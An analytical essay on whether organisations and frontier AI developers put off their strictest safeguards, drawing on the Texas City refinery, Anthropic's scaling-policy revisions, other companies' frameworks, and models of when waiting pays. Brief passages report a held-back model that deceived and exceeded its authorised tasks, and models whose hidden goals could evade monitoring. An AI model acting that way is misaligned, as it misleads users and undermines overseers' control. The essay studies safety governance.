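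Process safety was getting worse over the same period. Between 2002 and 2004, incidents in which a hazardous material escaped rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process safety tasks completed on time fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The site's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since 2003, when BP removed it from the formula for bonuses. Process accidents are also easy to ignore because they are rare, however serious they are, according to an internal presentation from August 2004.

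Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the workers closest to the equipment. Those workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The consultants also found that it was more acceptable for managers to avoid spending on equipment because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". This reasoning is close to the engineer's in the procrastination example, except that a successor bears the consequences of waiting.

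The Baker Panel concluded that BP and other companies had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. According to the CSB, federal workplace inspectors made the same mistake, concentrating on sites with high injury rates and paying less attention to rare catastrophes.

These findings are good evidence that success with common harms can hide poor control of severe ones, but weaker evidence that work on common harms used up the effort that severe ones needed. The Baker Panel found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and thought this "may have undermined" process safety. But the CSB put much of the blame on cost-cutting. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely. The company chose a cheaper option, so the obstacle to that safeguard was cost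 rather than seat-belt campaigns. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

The case applies well to a deployer such as the electricity operator, whose severe risk is also a physical failure with known remedies. If better policies and bias tests raise the operator's maturity score, its board could easily feel reassured about the rerouting tool, which the score barely covers. The case applies less well to loss of control over a frontier model, because developers have no known remedy, comparable to the flare, that they could neglect.

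### Can a manager override the queue?

Starvation happens when a scheduler always follows its rule, but a manager who sees the problem can change the order. In the earlier example, the manager could take the whole team off routine work and finish the 50-unit project in five weeks, with the same backlog as under the reserve. CMMI and Microsoft's model both allow reordering, and the Australian Signals Directorate did something similar when it moved an urgent control from level 3 to level 2.

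The head of the Texas City refinery did see the problem. He commissioned the consultants' survey and accepted its findings. When BP's refining executives ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, he argued that it was too deep and got less than half of it restored. The executives had considered stepping in further at the refinery but didn't because injury rates had improved, even though those rates indicated almost nothing about the danger.

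Letting people choose the order of their tasks doesn't guarantee a better order. The doctors and auditors could have started with the hard cases, but under pressure they tended to start with easier ones. Dierynck and Peters tested whether auditors resisted this tendency more when they felt that the work was their own, and found no evidence that they did. Peters advises team leaders to set the order of tasks during planning, before the pressure builds.

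The Texas City case can't be used to estimate how often managers fail to intervene, because investigators write long reports about refineries that explode, not about those where someone stopped routine work in time. Outside scrutiny also seems to help once it arrives. The CSB made 26 recommendations, though only after 15 people had died, and had closed 25 of them by April 2025, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

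Overriding the queue also works better for tasks that can be finished. A single decision to spend five weeks on the failover plan is enough. But watching the rerouting tool is ongoing work once the tool controls the switches, and a manager who relies on overrides would have to argue successfully every week for putting it ahead of routine work.

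## Have frontier AI companies put off their strictest safeguards?

Frontier AI companies have partly put off their strictest safeguards. They wrote policies on catastrophic misuse early, and Anthropic had its first set of strict safeguards running when it released the first model that might need them. But in 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define the next set by the time the first was in use, and it dropped that promise in March 2025. In February 2026 it turned the most demanding security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met a threshold at which it recommends those measures.

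### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

An if-then commitment is a promise to introduce a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular ability. For example, if a model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, its developer must block such requests and protect the model from theft. The ability that triggers the safeguard is a capability threshold, so a company that makes these commitments stages its safeguards by hazard. It doesn't have to pay for protection against abilities that no model has yet, and people who disagree about when those abilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond.

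Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

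| Level | Models it covers | Main safeguards in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers, rules on acceptable use, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show low-level autonomy | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat, automated detection of misuse, and testing in which experts try and fail to get dangerous help |
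| ASL-4 | Blank, with a promise to define it before training ASL-3 models | Blank |

Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company handled bias, misinformation and privacy separately, so it did not have to address everyday risks before severe ones, whereas a deployer working through a maturity model might. Any postponement would therefore affect only safeguards against catastrophes, with those against the worst ones coming last.

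Anthropic also allowed for lead time. It designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines extra computing power with better training methods. An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has effective compute growing ninefold in a year. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a sixfold margin lasts

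ln 6 / ln *g* years.

For *g* = 9, the margin is about ten months. Anthropic planned to test at least every three months, so even a warning that came three months late would leave nearly seven. If progress were twice as fast, *g* would be 81 and the margin would be five months, so a late warning could leave only two.

Some safeguards take longer than that to build. In 2023, Anthropic said that if a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause training until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place. Under that rule, leaving ASL-4 undefined mainly put Anthropic's own schedule at risk.

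### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any early definition to become outdated. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". But it committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to settling the warning tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic then loosened these terms. In version 2.0 of the policy (October 2024), it stopped fixing its tests in advance and dropped the sixfold margin, because it considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise figure. In version 2.1 (March 2025), it dropped the promise about the next level, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels and that the promise therefore added needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.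 Less than two months later it upgraded to ASL-3, which would have been the deadline for keeping the original promise.

Anthropic delivered part of what it had promised. In version 2.1 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and it split its threshold for AI research into two. This version specified which abilities would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3, but not what those safeguards would be. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had "intentionally left" the later levels "largely undefined".

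Anthropic seems to have revised its thresholds in response to new information. It had learned that a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, and it reorganised its list to match. That doesn't explain why Anthropic abandoned its deadline for the safeguards without setting another, because a company can write down the protections for one threshold whether or not that threshold fits neatly into a level.

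### ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included AI filters (classifiers) that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. They also included tighter protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

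This is good evidence against a general charge of postponement. Anthropic had described the level twenty months earlier and published outline plans for the safeguards in October 2024. The safeguards were working by the time the first model that might need them went on sale. Anthropic (2026) gives the policy some of the credit, because making the safeguards a condition of release made their importance clear to a growing staff. This is a company's account of its own rule, but the dates are consistent with it.

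However, Anthropic had also made ASL-3 easier to meet and harder to trigger. Eight days before the activation, in version 2.2, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little. This is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same view if its security had already met the old standard.

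The change to the trigger is easier to defend. Under the 2023 policy, passing half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources would have been enough for a model to require ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. The trigger had always been a stand-in while the company learned more about the threat, and Anthropic now believed that abilities at the original threshold did not justify ASL-3. It announced this revision well before the safeguards were due.

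### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model arrives before its safeguards | Pause training or deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
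| ASL-4 safeguards | Promised but never clearly defined | No longer mentioned |

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it kept its existing ASL-3 protections and weakened only what it had promised to do later. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals, and suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

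The loss of the commitment to pause matters most, because that commitment had made it tolerable to leave the ASL-4 safeguards unspecified. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop if it develops a model before anyone has specified the safeguards for it.

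The old commitment was never absolute. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. A company under commercial pressure will probably end up with weaker protection under the new arrangement, because doing nothing now leaves the lower level in place.

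The change to the AI research threshold looks more like a postponement. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed the threshold from its policy two weeks later.

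The clearest sign of indefinite postponement under staging by hazard is a developer redefining a threshold as its models approach it, and this episode fits that description more closely than any other in Anthropic's record. Two things count in the company's favour. First, it had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and these contain some of what an affirmative case would. In version 3.0 it went further and promised Risk Reports every three to six months on all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Second, it declared the new, higher threshold met within nine months. The change therefore delayed the trigger, although the duties attached to it are now lighter.

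### RAND's security levels and the limits of one company

Anthropic also argues that one company can't build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Its example comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
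|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

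Each level above 2 assumes an attacker with at least ten times the budget of the level below. At level 5, the attacker may be able to recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that reaching this level is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". A private company can't check its staff against secret intelligence files or inspect every factory that supplies its chips.

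That is a good reason not to promise level 5. But the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was level 4, which the quotation doesn't cover. The case for moving level 4 has to be based on its cost and what competitors do.

Anthropic has at least started on stronger security. In version 3.0 it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. By early April 2026 Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Another was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) that would match or beat all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.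 Anthropic is therefore still working on security, but it no longer requires itself to finish that work before crossing the threshold.

### Competitors, ambiguous tests and the critics

Anthropic's central argument for version 3.0 is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt governments and other companies to act together, but by 2026 it considered the political climate hostile to regulation.

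Anthropic found the thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon with their help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

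Ambiguity alone is a poor reason for weaker safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and activated its safeguards. Anthropic's narrower argument is that a developer unsure whether its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade anyone else to act. That helps explain why the thresholds did not lead other companies and governments to act, but not why Anthropic had to change its own promises.

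Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he accepted that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argues that when declaring that a threshold has been crossed would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, a company has a reason not to declare it, and the public may get a misleading picture of the risk.

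Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let others believe the pause commitment was binding. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own commitments without adding transparency in return.

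Williams and Freund reach a mixed verdict. They were negative at first, largely because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have left the promise in place and honoured it, which on its own reasoning would have let less careful rivals take the lead. It could have left the promise in place and used the exception for rivals, which would have rewarded it for understating risks. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its models. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't honour.

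The competitor argument explains why a company might refuse to promise to stop alone, but not why Anthropic made so few promises that would barely weaken its competitive position. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and a requirement that the board approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Either would have made it harder for other work to crowd out the strictest safeguards. Anthropic says that the Roadmap should also do this, by forcing progress on work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but Anthropic can revise the Roadmap's goals.

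### The research threshold in November 2026

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still in force at the beginning of December, according to Anthropic's policy page. Under this version, the company reaches its threshold for automated research if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

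Anthropic had already adjusted this definition twice. In April it specified that overall AI progress must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. In July it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up progress, but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes make the definition clearer and rule out some ways of reaching the threshold.

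*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's successive filings for its share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

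Outside evaluators had thought the threshold might be closer than Anthropic's public statements suggested. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access to a private version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's wider estimate as also about double, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. A range that wide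 makes a threshold of 2 hard to use.

Version 3.4 lists two sets of measures for this threshold. Anthropic plans to complete its moonshot security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models systematically for bad tendencies, and publish the results with outside review. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet those recommendations on its own. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not steal its models or use them for catastrophic harm, which would probably take security close to RAND's level 4. It should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse the models.

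Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will match them. The most likely situation is between these two, with several rivals close behind and safeguards that outsiders cannot fully assess. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

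Events here fit Anthropic's incentive argument better. The company declared the threshold once doing so no longer triggered a very burdensome duty, and before it thought any released model had crossed it. The prospectus may have helped, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. But the change that made the declaration easier also made it less useful, since the 2025 policy would have required stronger security to come before the model.

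It is too early to say that the safeguards are late. Anthropic based its finding on future models, so it may still have time to prepare, and safeguards that take a long time to put in place require an early finding. But Zinner points out that the company has not said which models it has in mind or when it expects them, so outsiders can't compare their timing with its security plans.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42

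Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps, but they differ on when the company must fill them.

| Company and version | Safeguards specified | Left open | When the gap must close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Current ASL-3 protections, and company plans for each threshold | Detailed controls for later thresholds | No fixed point |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability | "Critical" capability | Before further development of a Critical model |
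| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels for misuse and AI research | Models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor | No fixed point |
| G42, February 2025 | Its first thresholds | More advanced thresholds | After a model reaches the first |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one rated Critical could open up new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards for a High model in place before releasing it. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. Anthropic made the same commitment in 2023 but later dropped it. As long as OpenAI keeps its commitment, the lack of specified Critical safeguards can delay its own models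 without putting anyone else at risk.

OpenAI has also changed its triggers. In the same version, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic ability and moved autonomous replication to a list of research subjects. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In July 2025, however, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution and switched on the matching safeguards, so, like Anthropic, it had safeguards in place when it first applied a strict level.

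Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. It presents these as recommendations for the whole field, and has said since February 2025 that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later. In September 2025 DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Its clearest gap concerns models that could pursue hidden goals in ways monitoring can't catch. It describes safeguards for these models as a matter for research. Like the low grades for existential safety, this gap may reflect the state of the science more than the order in which the company works.

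G42, an Abu Dhabi company, builds the delay into its framework. It will start defining a more advanced threshold, with stronger safeguards, only when a model reaches an existing one. Anthropic promised in 2023 to have each new level defined by the time a model reached the level below. If a model reaches G42's next threshold a year after the first, and the safeguards take eighteen months to build, they will be six months late unless G42 holds the model back. G42 could remove most of this delay by drafting the next threshold now, even if it has to revise the draft later.

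### Models that companies held back

A company can also hold a model back without a binding rule. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

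OpenAI gave up a planned release over deception and overreach, which is evidence against the view that companies always put off their hardest safety work. Both problems are closely related to loss of control, and neither was among the abilities OpenAI tracked in its 2025 framework. However, customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to give up the release. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service is a harder test of a company's priorities, because it is very expensive and customers wouldn't notice it.

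On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was voluntary; the company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

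The pause fits Anthropic's claim that it would still stop when it saw good reason to, and it weakens the charge that version 3.0 was simply a way to let the company carry on. But the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it before its own security reaches the level it recommends to others. Pausing general release also does not in itself stop a developer from using a new model internally, which is where a model that speeds up AI research would mostly be used.

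## When is it right to do the basics first?

It is right to do the basics first when a safeguard against severe risk depends on them, or when there is time to finish both the basics and the safeguard before the hazard arrives. A safeguard usually depends on a few basics for one AI system, which take much less time than completing a whole maturity level across the company. There is little evidence that organisations have to develop in a fixed order.

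### What a safeguard needs from the basics

Suppose the electricity operator wants to be able to take back control of the switches if its rerouting tool starts making dangerous decisions. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) show how much preparation this kind of withdrawal takes for frontier developers whose models turn out to be dangerous after release. Such a developer has to identify threats, decide what will trigger action, give someone the authority to act, and arrange fallbacks for customers who rely on the model. It also has to monitor the model so that someone notices when a trigger is reached. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise treats set thresholds and continuous logging as necessary support for any restriction or shutdown.

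Many of these practices belong to the lower levels of maturity models, so the argument from prerequisites is serious. If an operator installed an emergency switch without logs or a decision-maker, nobody would know when to press it. But the operator needs each practice for only one tool, as this illustrative list shows.

| Basic practice | What withdrawing the rerouting tool requires |
|---|---|
| Inventory | An entry for this tool, with its supplier and what it controls |
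| Logging | Records of this tool's commands and the state of the network |
| Incident response | A rehearsed plan for this failure, with triggers |
| Authority to stop | Someone on every shift who can act without asking a director |
| Training | Control-room staff who can still route power by hand |
| Access security | Limits on who can change the tool or its triggers |
| Company-wide AI policy | Nothing |
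| Bias tests on the hiring tool | Nothing |
| Privacy review of the billing tool | Nothing |

If the full programme of basics took twelve months, the parts in the first six rows might take three. The operator still needs one quick search across the whole company, because it can't prioritise a dangerous tool it doesn't know about. That search only has to record what each tool is and what it can do.

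Other prerequisites are harder to limit to one tool. Vorvoreanu and colleagues argue that senior leaders are often the only people who can improve an organisation's foundations, and that no organisation should expect high maturity without first building collaboration between disciplines. This is plausible, since the operator's data scientists will probably design a poor failover system if they never talk to its control room. But an executive can back one project, and put the right people on it, long before the company's culture changes. The evidence for the order is also limited, because Vorvoreanu and colleagues asked practitioners which practices seemed more or less mature, and had not yet piloted the model when they published it.

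### Do organisations really develop in stages?

Nolan's model of computing in companies, an ancestor of today's maturity models, is old enough for researchers to have checked its predictions. King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, trace it to a 1973 paper based on three firms. Spending on computing in these firms seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, which Nolan divided into four stages at its turning points. In these stages, companies introduced computers, let their use spread quickly, imposed controls, and finally integrated computing into the business. Nolan expected costs to grow slowly in the fourth stage.

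Costs kept rising fast, and by 1979 Nolan had extended the model to the six stages it is now known for. King and Kraemer objected that he had rewritten the premises to fit a changed conclusion. They also cited a study in which the computing budgets of Californian local governments grew roughly in a straight line. Another study, of 273 organisations, did not confirm Nolan's prediction that more mature computing departments would manage their data more formally.

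King and Kraemer's own study covered 56 cities in ten countries. The cities with the most "mature" computing policies also had the most problems with computing. King and Kraemer suggested that the cities had not yet refined these policies enough, or that Nolan was too optimistic about how organisations learn. The cities may also have adopted the policies because they already had problems, so the study doesn't show that mature policies cause harm. Still, its findings fit poorly with a model in which maturity brings control.

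*Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems* (Mahmood and Becker, 1985) was more favourable. It found a significant relationship between Nolan's maturity measures and users' satisfaction, although the individual measures were weak predictors. However, a company could reach a satisfying level of maturity in any order, so the result provides little evidence about the sequence.

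Later models have the same weakness. Mettler and Ballester (2021), in *Maturity Models in Information Systems*, review 129 papers and list many critics of such models, including King and Kraemer and, also in 1984, Benbasat and colleagues. In the paradox they describe, managers most want a maturity model when a practice is new and there are too few organisations to test the model on. Once there are enough, most managers no longer need the advice. AI governance is still at the early point. Mettler and Ballester think speculative guidance can be useful then, and it can, as long as nobody mistakes the suggested order for a tested one.

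*A decade of digital maturity models* (Thordsen and Bick, 2023) reviewed 64 publications on models that guide companies in adopting digital technology. Only nine offered data linking higher maturity to better business performance, and consultancies published five of those. Evidence that AI maturity models reduce severe risk will be even harder to collect, because researchers can measure business performance every year, whereas a severe AI failure may never happen at the firms they study.

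One practice can still depend on another, even if there is no evidence for a general order. The operator's engineers know that a trigger is useless without monitoring, and a study of 273 companies isn't needed to establish that. But a manager who wants severe-risk work to wait for a basic practice should be able to name the step in that work that would fail without the practice.

### What waiting can buy

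A company may also wait because it doesn't yet know what to build. Anthropic gave this reason for leaving its later safety levels undefined. It can be a good reason, because a safeguard designed for the wrong system wastes effort that could have gone into bias tests or security updates.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait to see how the technology develops. Tewari works at a venture capital firm and writes about adopting AI, but a firm has the same three choices with safeguards. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, because a firm that has waited can still decline a bad investment. But a pilot builds skill inside the firm, which waiting does not, and it is the better choice when the expected value of that skill exceeds the pilot's cost. The electricity operator could simulate failures of the rerouting tool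 and practise taking over by hand, even before it knows which version of the tool it will use.

In Tewari's model, early commitment is also safer when a system can benefit from later improvements without an expensive rebuild. Safeguards also differ in how well they carry over to later versions. A manual override should work with almost any version of the rerouting tool, so the operator loses little by building it early, whereas a filter tuned to one version's mistakes may be useless after the next update.

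Tewari's model has no disaster that can happen while the firm waits. To include one, suppose the operator's safeguard takes a team 18 months, and the operator will learn in six months which of several designs is right. If it guesses now and is right, the safeguard is ready in month 18. If it guesses wrong, it wastes six months of work and finishes in month 24, the same as if it had waited. Write *p* for the chance of guessing right and *q* for the chance that the hazard arrives between months 18 and 24. Write *H* for the harm the safeguard would then have prevented, measured in months of the team's work. Starting now is better when

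*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × 6.

If there are two equally likely designs and a blackout would be as bad as losing 1,000 months of the team's work, the operator should start now if *q* is above 0.6%. With ten equally likely designs, *q* would have to be above 5.4%. Waiting is therefore easier to defend when nobody knows what a good safeguard looks like, as with loss of control. But if the harm were also a hundred times greater, the threshold would fall to 0.054%. If the hazard can't occur before month 24, *q* is zero and waiting adds no risk.

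*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate policy exercise with the same trade-off. A planner can cut emissions at once or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and an irreversible tipping point could come soon. Waiting may suit the operator, because it could learn a lot from a few months in a simulator. Frontier developers seem closer to the case for acting early, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence on AI's risks as slow to emerge and hard to assess.

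### Why slow and costly work can deserve an early start

*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) shows that a government trying to cut emissions can be wrong to insulate buildings before it rebuilds transport or industry, even though insulation costs less per tonne of carbon avoided. In the paper's simulation, it can be better to spend $25 to avoid a tonne of carbon in industry than $15 to avoid one in buildings.

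The result depends on how long the work takes. Cutting emissions requires long-lasting equipment such as clean power plants, and building it in a hurry costs more because skilled workers are scarce. Retrofitting every building in a country within three months would cost far more than doing it over three decades. Every sector has to reach zero emissions eventually, so the sectors with the most work to do, or the most expensive equipment, need an early start to avoid a rush. Investing early in such a sector avoids some emissions now and makes the later work cheaper.

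Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared their model with an older type in which a planner can choose any level of emissions each year, regardless of what was built before. They set up both models to meet the same emissions limit at the same total cost. In the older model's best plan, the planner spends $100 billion in the first year and immediately cuts global emissions by about 40%. In theirs, the planner spends $300 billion that year but cuts emissions much less, because most of the money goes into equipment that reduces emissions later. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, they note that the older plan would mean retrofitting 80% of buildings overnight. They advise governments to work backwards from the long-term goal to decide what has to start now.

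The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that people can't build quickly. Suppose its cost per month rises with the square of the pace of work. A job of *W* units finished in *T* months then costs

*W*² / *T*.

A job of 18 units costs 18 if the operator spreads it over 18 months, 27 over 12 months, and 54 over six. Starting late can therefore be expensive even when the safeguard is ready on time. Money also can't speed up every step. If the operator needs to test its failover system under peak winter demand, it has to wait for winter.

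The climate result has limits as an argument about AI. The model treats sectors as independent, so it doesn't cover cases where one task depends on another. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't entirely realistic, since cleaner electricity can make it cheaper to cut emissions elsewhere. They also assume that every sector must eventually reach zero, whereas a company may never need some of the safeguards it could build. A high price alone doesn't justify an early start either, because an expensive safeguard can wait if the operator can buy and install it in a week.

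The result also does not justify neglecting easy work. In the simulation, the planner invests in the cheaper sectors from the beginning too, although it pays more per tonne in the harder ones.

### A worked case with a hazard in 24 months

Suppose the rerouting tool will take over the switches in 24 months, the safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the full set of basics takes 12. If the operator finishes the basics first, the safeguard is ready in month 30, six months late. If separate teams do both at once, it is ready in month 18, six months early. The operator can start the safeguard as late as month 6, which leaves time to do the three months of real prerequisites first, but not all the basics.

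In practice, the hazard's arrival date is uncertain. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to arrive at any time from month 12 to month 36, so the average is still month 24. If the safeguard is ready in month *r* of that period, the chance that it is late is (*r* − 12) / 24, and the average time without protection is (*r* − 12)² / 48 months.

| Plan | Safeguard ready | If the hazard arrives in month 24 | Chance of being late if the date is uncertain | Average time without protection |
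|---|---|---|---|---|
| All basics first | Month 30 | 6 months late | 75% | 6.75 months |
| Only the prerequisites first | Month 21 | 3 months early | 37.5% | 1.7 months |
| Both at once | Month 18 | 6 months early | 25% | 0.75 months |

Doing all the basics first leaves the network unprotected for nine times as long, on average, as doing both at once. Because of the square in the formula, each extra month of delay also does more damage than the one before. Even the fastest plan has a one in four chance of being late, although it seemed to leave plenty of time when the date was set.

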